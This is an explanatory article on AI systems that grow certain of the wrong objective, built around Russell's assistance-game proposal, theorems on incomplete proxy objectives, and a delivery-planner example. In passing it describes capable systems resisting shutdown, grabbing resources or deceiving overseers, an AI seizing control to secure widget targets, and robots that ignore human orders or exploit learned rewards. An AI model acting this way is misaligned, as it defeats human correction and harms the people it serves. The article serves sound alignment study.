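# AI systems that become certain of the wrong objective

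## What it means for an AI system to be certain of its objective

An AI system's objective is what the system tries to bring about. Engineers usually write it as a function that scores each outcome, and the system picks the action with the best expected score. The true objective is the scoring function that would match what the people who rely on the system want, which they have often never put into words. The function the system actually has, whether a programmer wrote it or a learning algorithm produced it, is a proxy objective, and it can differ from the true one.

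Some researchers hope to narrow the gap with systems that start out unsure of the objective and learn it by observing people. In the meantime, these systems let people's decisions override their own estimates, which is called deference. Such a system can still fail if it collects evidence, becomes confident of the wrong objective, and stops deferring.

### The fixed-objective design

Most AI systems start out with no uncertainty about their objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, calls this usual design the "standard model". In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes it as people building machines that optimise, feeding objectives into them, and letting them run. A route finder has a cost function and returns the sequence of roads that minimises it. A reinforcement learning system, which learns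 by trial and error, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) points out that other fields work the same way. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility, all on the assumption that somebody has already specified the objective.

The weak point is the person who sets the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020), Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, observes that anyone on the street would say a self-driving car should avoid collisions. But a car that puts safety above everything else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag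 in the wind. Avoiding collisions is a reasonable objective, but it leaves out most of what people want from a car.

People also leave things out when they instruct each other, and usually it does no harm. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Russell gives the example of sending someone for coffee. Without being told, the person knows not to kill for it, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert. A machine with a fixed objective has no such background knowledge, and is scored only on whether it gets the coffee.

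An AI system is certain of its objective when it acts as though no other objective were possible, whether or not it has a feeling of conviction. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell noted that some common kinds of reinforcement learning agent contain no representation of their objective. The reward shaped them during training, and they have no way to consider whether it was the wrong one. Other systems assign probabilities to several possible objectives and become certain when nearly all the probability is on one of them.

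### Russell's alternative

The worry predates most of the technology. Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. Russell believes Turing had fixed, badly chosen objectives in mind, though Turing does not say so in the passage Russell quotes. Russell takes the phrase "putting a purpose into the machine" from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote about the danger in 1960. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent robot that is ordered to make paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory.

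Russell's own proposal dates from 2014, when, according to Quanta Magazine, it occurred to him that the purpose of AI ought to be the overall quality of human experience. He still had to work out how a machine would know what that was. A conversation with Bostrom a few months later suggested that the machine could use inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell had proposed in 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method infers what a person was trying to achieve from how they behaved.

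*Human Compatible* condenses the proposal into three principles:

1. The machine has no objective except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine does not know at the outset what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate evidence about what they prefer.

Russell intends these principles as guidance for designers, not as laws for a machine to look up and obey. In them, "preferences" covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" includes commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. The machine should learn a person's preferences without adopting them. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person likes coffee, but should not start wanting coffee itself.

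The assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea, in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows. In such a game, a machine that is unsure of the objective can have a reason to let the person switch it off. Russell and colleagues derived this result in a model called the off-switch game.

This has only partly replaced the older design in the textbook. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell describes the objective in the first three editions as something people give to the machine, and in the fourth as a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that the machine has to infer. But he conceded to 80,000 Hours that the change reached only the opening chapters, and that the technical material after them still assumed a known goal, cost or reward.

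### How a system weighs possible objectives

For example, a delivery firm might use planning software to choose between two routes each night, a cheap one along the ring road and a shorter, faster one with a toll. On some nights the firm's owner chooses the route herself, and the software treats her choice as evidence of what she wants.

The planner considers two hypotheses, either that the owner cares about cost or that she cares about speed. These make up its hypothesis space, the set of objectives it treats as possible. Before it sees her make a choice, it gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the prior.

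The system also needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices, since people misread screens and change their minds. Suppose it assumes that the owner picks the route that suits her objective four times in five and the other route once. Researchers call a person noisily rational if she chooses better options more often than worse ones, with a set rate of error.

One night she picks the cheap route. Suppose that, of a hundred owners, fifty care about cost and fifty care about speed. Forty of the cost-minded owners would pick the cheap route, and so would ten of the speed-minded ones, by mistake. Forty of the fifty owners who pick the cheap route therefore care about cost, so the planner should raise its probability that this owner cares about cost from 50 per cent to 80 per cent. The revised probabilities are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next night.

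This is Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, multiply its prior probability by the probability of the observed choice if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

posterior probability ∝ prior probability × probability of the choice under that hypothesis

Because updating multiplies probabilities, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there, whatever the owner does. Any hypothesis outside the planner's space in effect has probability zero.

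People often make such inferences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell gives the example of a man who walks up to a cash machine, presses some buttons and takes money. Anyone watching assumes he is making a withdrawal. If he steps back and does it again, the watcher starts to wonder, then sees a camera crew and concludes that he is acting in a film. The watcher can conclude this because they were able to consider acting as an explanation. Somebody who had never heard of films would have to choose among the remaining explanations, and might well decide he was a thief.

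The assumption about how people choose matters just as much. In *Human Compatible*, a robot sees a woman accept the window seat an airline has assigned her, without checking whether an aisle seat is free, and infers that she probably doesn't strongly prefer the aisle. This inference depends on her having noticed which seat she had and not being in a hurry. Researchers use the word misspecification both for a hypothesis space that lacks the true objective and for a false model of how people choose.

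### Facts, objectives and being right

An AI planner can be unsure whether the ring road is icy but certain that its owner cares only about cost. AI has had good tools for handling uncertainty about facts for decades. Russell observes that the field accepted uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions in the 1980s, but continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective. That assumption works well for chess but badly for medical treatment, where the wishes of patients, families, doctors and insurers differ from case to case and nobody knows them all in advance.

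Doubt about facts doesn't make up for a lack of doubt about the objective, and can even make things worse. A piece from the Future of Life Institute gives the example of the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Even if the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, it has reason to keep pouring, because its score depends only on the cauldron being full and more water might make that slightly more certain. It never considers that Mickey might also care about a dry floor.

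Doubt about the objective changes a system's behaviour only if the doubt can be reduced, a point that Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes in a single sentence. Suppose a planner is split evenly between cost and speed and can never learn anything more about what its owner wants. It would choose exactly as a planner with a fixed objective of half cost and half speed would, because averaging over the two possibilities gives each route the same score as the fixed objective does. If more evidence can arrive, the planner may do better to wait or to ask its owner, since it could learn something that would change its choice. A planner that is all but certain of its objective has, by its own estimate, almost nothing left to learn, and so almost no reason to consult her.

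A machine can be certain of its objective and still be wrong. The planner's 80 per cent describes its own belief about whether the owner cares about cost, and that belief can be mistaken. Russell says that a machine that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring altogether. If it initially gave any probability to the person's actual preferences, it becomes more correct as it becomes more certain, and the loss of deference does no harm. If it ruled those preferences out at the start, it may still become certain, typically of the available hypothesis closest to the truth, and it may be unable to distinguish this case from the first.

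### The planner's two mistakes

The owner of the delivery firm wants the neighbours to sleep and does not much care about cost or speed. When she chooses the route herself, she takes the ring road because the toll road runs past their bedroom windows, and the ring road also happens to be cheaper.

The planner therefore becomes certain that she cares about cost. Each time she picks the ring road, the probability it assigns to that objective rises further above 80 per cent. Its calculations are correct, and its predictions look excellent because an owner who wanted to save money would have made the same choices.

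The planner also treats noise as irrelevant. Noise is an attribute, meaning a way outcomes can differ that an objective may or may not count, and neither of the planner's hypotheses counts it. Even a reliable decibel reading for every street in the city would not change any score.

Now suppose the city suspends the toll for a month. The road past the houses becomes both the cheaper and the faster route, so the planner sends the van down it at three in the morning without asking. A planner that still thought cost and speed were equally likely to be its objective would do the same. Uncertainty between these two hypotheses would not have helped the neighbours, because neither hypothesis includes the effect on them.

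If the owner corrects the planner the next night by choosing the ring road, the planner treats her choice as one of the mistakes she makes one time in five. She would be equally likely to make this mistake whether she cared about cost or speed, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Russell describes the same problem on a larger scale. A machine has a long list of things a woman might care about in the climate, including sea level, rainfall and hurricanes, but not the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange would help a little with the items on the list, the machine will do it.

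### Why power to act raises the stakes

If software sends a van down the wrong street at night, it wakes some people up, and the owner can uninstall it in the morning. People have dealt with bad objectives in roughly this way so far. Russell writes that as long as machines were stupid and their scope was narrow, there was a good chance of being able to switch the machine off, fix the problem and try again. That chance shrinks as the machine gains options. For a capable system with a fixed objective, the best plan may include preventing a shutdown, acquiring resources, or deceiving people about its objective until they can no longer change it. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without trying to prevent it, is therefore most important in highly capable systems, but it is also hardest to rely on in them.

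Russell's favourite present-day example is social media. He argues that algorithms that select content to maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable instead of finding what they like, and that people with extreme views are more predictable. He blames such algorithms for a good deal of political damage. His evidence for this is limited, and he told 80,000 Hours that the account was hypothetical because he had not seen the companies' code.

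The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a wrong objective got into a system that reached billions of people, whatever the algorithm did to politics. By Russell's account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in an online exchange that nobody would be stupid enough to put a wrong objective into a powerful machine. Russell brought up clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook no longer used them and, when Russell asked why, said that they had been the wrong objective.

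Learning the objective removes one source of such errors, the designer's incomplete list of goals. But a system that has learned the wrong objective and become certain of it is in the same position as the older machines. In Russell's words, it "won't ask permission". How much this matters depends on what people have entrusted to the system. Russell thinks a mistake about how someone values paper clips against staples is hardly dire, but a mistake about how a gravely ill person weighs the length of her life against its quality is far more serious.

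## Listing what the objective may depend on

The designers of a system that learns its objective have to decide which attributes the objective may depend on. The delivery planner's designers listed cost and speed but left out noise.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes a general claim about gaps like this one. If outcomes differ in n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, a system that optimises the objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

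Variables are linked. A faster van makes more noise, and a firm can't spend the same money on both fuel and quieter tyres. A system that gives a variable no weight will therefore trade away any amount of it for the smallest gain in one it does count.

### When the ignored variables go to extremes

Russell said "often", which leaves open when the claim holds. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, addressed that question with the example of a car told to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction omits speed limits, traffic rules and the survival of the passengers. These omissions do little harm in ordinary driving, because the things people leave unsaid either correlate with the stated goal or hardly vary. For example, drivers who reach the airport quickly have nearly always kept their passengers alive. That correlation weakens as the car searches for faster routes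 and manoeuvres than any ordinary driver would try.

A lot depends on how unusual the target is. Armstrong imagines an AI that makes widgets. It can make 10 by conventional methods, 15 by working efficiently, 30 by inventing new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and devoting the universe to widgets. The takeover scores best if the AI's objective is to make as many as possible, but an AI whose objective is to make 15 seems to have no reason to do more than work efficiently.

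Armstrong shows that it does have a reason once the world contains random events. Let v be the number of widgets and let the score be −(v − 15)². The expected score then splits into two parts:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can make 15 widgets on average by working efficiently, which brings the squared gap between the average and the target to zero. It can still improve its score by reducing the variance to a level that no ordinary factory reaches. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers, or remove people who could interrupt production. Any other score that peaks at the target and curves down on both sides also penalises spread.

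The delivery planner could have the same problem. Suppose it has to deliver flour to a bakery at exactly four in the morning, and its score is minus the square of the number of minutes it is early or late. A van that leaves at the usual time arrives at four on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes, so its expected score is −36. A van that leaves an hour early, waits outside with the engine running and unloads at exactly four scores zero. Four o'clock is a normal delivery time, but the neighbours have had to listen to the engine for most of an hour.

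Armstrong's argument gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength. Armstrong acknowledges that some people find it far-fetched that an AI would take over the world to be sure of its 15 widgets. A planner that can only choose between three routes can do little to reduce variance, however it is scored, but it could do much more if it controlled departure times, drivers and suppliers.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

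In an essay for the website Edge, Russell wrote that nobody yet understood how much the risk from small errors in a machine's values might grow as its decision-making improved. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer this question for one kind of error, an attribute missing from the list of those the objective may depend on.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 on the state s. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The person can tell a robot about only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot gets a proxy utility that rises with each of those J attributes, and it gradually changes the world to maximize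 that proxy.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Suppose a firm has 12 units of resources to divide among low cost, speed and quiet, and its owner values all three equally. True value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on one of them adds less than the last. The planner's proxy is the same sum without the quiet term.

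| Low cost, speed, quiet | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The planner improves things at first, because the firm began with more quiet than it needed. True value is highest at an equal split, but the proxy keeps rising after that, so the planner keeps taking units from quiet. Once quiet has less than about 1.07 units, the owner is worse off than when the planner started. The move from the third row to the fourth raises the proxy by 0.17 and lowers true value by 4.43.

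### What makes the loss unbounded

How much the owner loses depends on where the floor is. If a noise law guaranteed at least one unit of quiet, the planner would stop at the third row, where the owner is only slightly worse off than at the start. Without such a law, the loss has no limit, because the logarithm of quiet goes to minus infinity as quiet approaches zero.

The shape of the owner's preferences matters too. If true value were the sum of the three amounts, every way of dividing 12 units would be worth 12, so ignoring quiet would not reduce true value.

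Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn these two points into general conditions. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worth less than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, a robot that fully optimises any fixed, incomplete proxy ends with utility no higher than u. A lower floor allows a lower u, and with no floor the loss is unbounded. The worked example satisfies the conditions if one measures each attribute by its logarithm, which has no floor.

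The proof starts with the state that has the highest proxy value among all feasible states worth at least u. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. If the floor is low enough, moving a little from an omitted attribute to one that the proxy counts gives a feasible state with a higher proxy value than any state worth at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up in a state worth less than u, however it searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that where compactness fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

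Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the worked example, this is one divided by the amount of the attribute the firm already has. At the start, low cost and speed each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and quiet has 0.125, so moving resources from quiet to the other two raises utility. At the equal split, all three sensitivities are 0.25. By the third row, quiet has a sensitivity of 1 and the others about 0.18, but the planner is still taking resources from quiet, which now lowers utility.

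Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a content recommendation website that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two they included in the proxy, utility rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. They calculated this with an invented utility function, so the example shows how the theorem works but is not evidence about real websites.

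### The remedies in the model

The simplest remedy is to make the robot keep all unmentioned attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. This is difficult because the robot must avoid changing many things that nobody has named. Designers have tried several ways to ensure this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person step in at regular intervals to switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before the person can react. The only safe option is then to switch it off at once. Stepping in can help if the robot never wastes resources, meaning it takes from an omitted attribute only as much as it needs to raise a listed one. The person can then list the attributes that currently have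 the highest sensitivity, and for small enough changes every gain in the proxy is a real gain. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to how quickly the person updates the proxy, and doesn't interfere with the updates.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. In each round, the person lists only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 8), the robot could hold speed at 2 and split the other ten units equally between low cost and quiet, which gives (5, 2, 5), with a true value of 3.91. Trading low cost against speed then gives (3.5, 3.5, 5), with a true value of 4.11. Further rounds bring the state closer to the equal split.

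All of these guarantees depend on the generous assumption that the person in the model knows every attribute that matters and how much each matters at the moment, even though they can't tell the robot everything at once. A designer who has never thought about noise lacks that knowledge and won't add noise to the proxy in a later round.

### When the list is complete but the weights are wrong

Listing every attribute people care about doesn't rule out disaster either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) respond to Neth, who criticized the earlier theorem for covering only proxies with missing attributes. They study proxies that include every attribute people care about and rise with each one, but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

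Such a proxy always leads to a state where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Some of these states can be terrible. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the range of possible states is bounded, every one of these states can be reached with some proxy of this kind, including the one people like least. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant and counts both meals served and customer satisfaction can end up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

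The result shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. The delivery example suggests that the weights have to be very wrong. If the planner gives quiet half its proper weight, it settles on (4.8, 4.8, 2.4), and true value is 4.01 instead of 4.16. To reach the last row of the table, it would have to give quiet about one six-hundredth of its proper weight. At least in this example, leaving quiet out is far worse than moderately misjudging its weight.

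The amount of detail needed depends on what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the detail in bits of information about the true objective. It finds that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy causes catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a modest number of bits can lead to better results than no guidance. The planner's first move, from (2, 2, 8) to (4, 4, 4), is an improvement of this sort.

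### Missing attributes and disobedience

So far the robot has optimised a proxy that somebody gave it. One might expect a system that learns the weights from a person's orders to detect when something is missing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested this in simulation.

In each round, a simulated person ordered a robot to take one of 10 actions, and the robot decided whether to comply. The actions differed in 10 attributes, and the person's true objective was a weighted sum of them. The robot did not know the weights, which were random numbers that could be positive or negative. The person was noisily rational, meaning that the probability of ordering an action was proportional to exp(value/2). An action with a value two points higher than another's was therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be ordered. The robot chose as its estimate the weights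 that made the past orders most probable and took the action that scored best under that estimate.

Milli and colleagues measured how often the robot obeyed, and how much more value it produced than a robot that always obeyed. When the robot's list matched the person's, the robot produced more value by sometimes disobeying. It learned to recognise the person's mistakes, and eventually followed an order only when that order was the best one available.

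They then gave some robots too few attributes and others too many. Robots with missing attributes obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that blindly followed every order. Robots with extra attributes obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot and in the long run reached the best possible result. A robot with missing attributes had no way to represent what the person wanted, whereas one with extra attributes could learn to give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

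This is a good reason for designers to list too many attributes rather than too few. But the simulation drew the attributes independently, and real attributes are often correlated. The ring road is both cheap and quiet, so a planner whose list omits noise can look obedient for months. Correlation also causes trouble for long lists. Armstrong warns that a system that sees only successful drives to the airport might infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because every drive produced some. It also can't learn that passengers should survive if none of its examples include a fatal crash or a driver slowing down to avoid one.

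### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

Milli and colleagues also prove that a robot never follows an order if no objective in its hypothesis space makes the ordered action the best one. An incomplete list of what the objective may depend on can therefore make a robot ignore a sensible order.

One example has three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two attributes. The action at (1, 1) is best if the weights on the attributes add up to a positive number, and the action at (−1, −1) is best if they add up to a negative number. No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so this robot must interpret a person's order to choose that action as a mistake.

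Suppose the owner of the delivery firm asks for a route through an industrial estate where nobody lives. It costs £25 and takes 60 minutes, while the ring road costs £20 and takes 50. The ring road is better whether she wants to save money or time, so a planner that considers only those two objectives prefers it, even if it is unsure which one she has. If the planner treats her request as evidence about her objective and then picks the best route by its own estimate, it won't take the estate road.

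Asking again doesn't help, because more requests can only move probability between the cost and speed hypotheses, and neither favours the estate. The planner is least responsive when the owner gives the clearest possible sign that she wants something else, since a route that is both slower and more expensive makes sense only if a third attribute matters to her. If noise were on the list, the same request would be strong evidence that she cared about it. Milli and colleagues also use their results to build a test for missing attributes, which makes the robot default to obeying when its model seems wrong.

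### Scoring means as if they were ends

Although surplus attributes did little harm in that simulation, a list of everything that people's choices seem to depend on would include some things that matter to people only because they lead to something else. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that a chess player protects the queen only because it helps to win the game, and a designer can score only wins and losses. The reasons behind everyday choices are harder to identify. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy.

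*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a system can go wrong if it values the means even slightly as an end. The example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0 per step, and when it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, worth −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal is worth a large reward M, but the system then returns to the common state and has to wait again.

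With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to keep moving through the cycle, which earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the stepping stone a score of 5, a twentieth of the goal's score. Under the proxy, cycling earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. A system that maximises the proxy stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

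More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that mix the true reward of each state with its value, which is the reward a person can expect to follow from being there. Any share of value in the mix, however small, leaves the system stuck on the stepping stone if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They show that such a proxy can arise from a common method of learning rewards, in which people choose between short stretches of behaviour and are assumed to judge only the rewards within each stretch. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the learned reward can be the value of each state instead of its true reward. In the three-state example, such a learned reward again produces the worst outcome.

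In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent, trained in 2018 on a reward learned from people, that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, while standing on the ladder kept earning learned reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is good, and it repeats this exercise forever because a cured patient would stop coming.

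The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a system can't reach the real goal often but can easily repeat some step towards it that is worth little in itself. Night deliveries fit that description, because the van can make only one delivery a night to each customer but can visit the petrol station any number of times. If the owner fills up the van before long runs, and the planner's list includes visits to the petrol station, the planner may learn to score those visits as something she wants.

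## Keeping open the possibilities that seem irrelevant

A designer who worries about an incomplete list might instruct the system not to rule something out merely because it seems irrelevant. The delivery planner needed a similar instruction to keep considering noise. Such an instruction is hard to write for several reasons, and solving one difficulty doesn't solve the others.

### Judging relevance with the beliefs in doubt

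The instruction is meant to catch errors in the planner's beliefs, but the planner has to use those same beliefs to decide which neglected attributes might matter. It believes that noise matters no more than the colour of the van, so it has no reason to consider noise over colour.

Telling the planner to consider how it might be wrong doesn't solve this problem. It could be wrong in endless ways, so it has to judge which are plausible, and that judgment also comes from its model of the owner.

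AI researchers have known about a related problem since 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how a reasoning system can work out what stays the same when it acts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later broadened it into the question of how a system picks out what is relevant in a world with unlimited features. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) extends it to values and argues that any fixed encoding of values will be a poor fit for situations that the AI system itself creates. For example, a system might learn that transparency means giving clear explanations, then later become able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. The old encoding doesn't specify whether people wanted clear explanations or faithful ones.

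Spizzirri argues from examples like this one and doesn't say how quickly an encoding goes out of date. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a narrow tool that people monitor. A list of cost, speed and noise might be adequate for years for a planner with three routes, but it might no longer be adequate once the firm starts using delivery drones.

### Attributes that have no name

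Being uncertain about an attribute is different from being unaware of it. A planner that is uncertain about noise has a variable for noise and a range of possible weights for it, while a planner that is unaware of noise has no such variable. A programmer can give noise a 5 per cent chance of mattering, but can't do the same for an attribute that nobody on the project has thought of.

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons people routinely can't write one. Some terms cost too much to draft or enforce, courts can't verify some facts, and people can't predict or even imagine everything that might happen. The paper's example is an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday for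 $200. The order looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

People also leave gaps on purpose. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's summary, the economist Jean Tirole argued in 2009 that parties to a contract may choose not to cover every contingency because the effort of learning about them would be biased and wasteful, with each side partly trying to protect itself from the other. A designer doesn't bargain with a planner in this way, but must stop thinking up attributes at some point. The right time to stop depends on how much the next attribute would matter, and the designer can't know that before thinking of it.

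Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps with knowledge from outside the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase is in her way, she walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward function counts only boxes will ignore the vase.

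Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult outside norms as the worker does. They don't propose building the norms in, because they consider that as impossible as writing a complete contract. A system trained on large amounts of human text has words for vases and sleeping neighbours, so it can represent more things than a planner built by hand, but having a word for noise doesn't give noise any weight in the system's objective.

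### Things that nobody could change

We can learn what someone thinks about an attribute from their choice only if the options differed in that attribute. Suppose the city starts letting delivery software brighten the street lamps along a van's route. The owner could never do this before, so none of her recorded choices changed the lamps. Those choices are equally probable whether she would love brighter lamps, hate them or not care. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the planner's prior about lamps unchanged, even after ten thousand nights of her choices.

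*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a more serious case. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it contains oxygen in spite of what they do. A system that infers preferences from the results of human action won't find this one. Shah and colleagues think this hardly matters for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. The sky that Russell's climate machine turns orange is a similar case, since nobody has ever had to choose the sky's colour. When a system can make changes that people never could, it has less human behaviour from which to learn whether people want them.

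### Doubts that cancel out

Suppose the designer does give the planner a variable for lamp brightness. Knowing nothing about the owner's taste in lamps, the designer makes it equally likely that she would value the change at +10 or at −10. Brighter lamps also let the van drive a little faster, which is worth 1. The expected value of brightening them is

1 + ½(10) + ½(−10) = 1

Leaving the lamps alone is worth 0, so the planner brightens them. A planner with no variable for brightness would have done the same.

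The cause is the same averaging that makes a planner act as if its objective were fixed when it is evenly split between cost and speed as the right objective. Here the average weight of brightness is zero, so the planner is free to push it to an extreme, as with any omitted attribute. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an alternative to learning more before acting, in which the planner avoids risk instead of maximising the average.

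Treating good and bad as equally likely may also be a poor assumption. People have arranged streets, houses and working hours to suit themselves, so a large change nobody asked for is more likely to annoy than please them.

### The price of keeping everything open

If the planner avoids any change that might be bad, it will leave the lamps alone. But every route also puts exhaust into the air, wears down the road and may wake a dog. If the planner gives full weight to every objective under which one of these effects is a disaster, it will reject every route and keep the van in the depot, and the bakery will get no flour, which is a disaster under a more ordinary objective.

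The calculations also become infeasible. If each of thirty attributes may or may not matter, there are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, before the planner considers how much each attribute matters. To compare one of these objectives with a choice the owner made, the planner may have to work out what she would have done if that were her objective.

Any system that works at all must therefore ignore nearly everything, and the designer is back to deciding what it may ignore.

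### How a system drops possibilities by itself

The planner may ignore noise even if the designer put it on the list. Designers often choose a prior that favours objectives with few attributes, because these are quicker to learn and less likely to fit accidents in the data. Suppose the prior treats cost as certain to matter and gives noise a 5 per cent chance of mattering too. The ring road is cheap and quiet, so "cost alone" and "cost and noise" predict the owner's choices equally well, and the odds stay at 19 to 1 against noise. If the planner saves computing time by deleting every hypothesis below 10 per cent, it deletes "cost and noise", and no later evidence can raise that hypothesis's probability above zero.

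A system can also leave an attribute out of its model of the world. Some systems plan with a simplified model that is trained only to predict what affects the current objective. A route planner scored on cost and time could learn to represent each street by its length, toll and usual traffic. The model can predict cost and time from these without recording where the houses are, so it may leave them out. If the owner later tells the planner to avoid noise near houses, it won't have the information to do so.

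### A small probability for everything

Statisticians have a rule against assigning a prior probability of zero to anything logically possible. They call it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Russell gives the same advice in *Human Compatible* without using the name: "Always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible."

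Keeping a possibility open is easy if the designer already has the right variable. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie learns how much a woman called Harriet values paper clips compared with staples. She might want to get rid of staples, and Robbie can allow for this if his prior includes negative values. But suppose she values a paper clip at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. If each of Robbie's hypotheses is a single number, none of them describes her, however widely he spreads his probabilities.

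A designer could try to cover the remaining possibilities with a catch-all hypothesis that the owner cares about something else. The catch-all gets a small probability, so the planner is never completely certain of its other hypotheses. But applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable each of the owner's choices would be if the catch-all were true, and "something else" is too vague to determine those probabilities.

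One solution is to assume that under the catch-all she is equally likely to choose any route. Suppose there are three routes: the ring road, the toll road and the slow, expensive road through the industrial estate. An owner who cares about cost takes the ring road eight times in ten and each of the others once. The planner initially assigns 99 per cent probability to cost and 1 per cent to the catch-all. Each time she asks for the estate road, the odds of the catch-all against cost rise by a factor of 3.3. After four requests the catch-all is more likely than cost, which is a sign that the planner is missing something.

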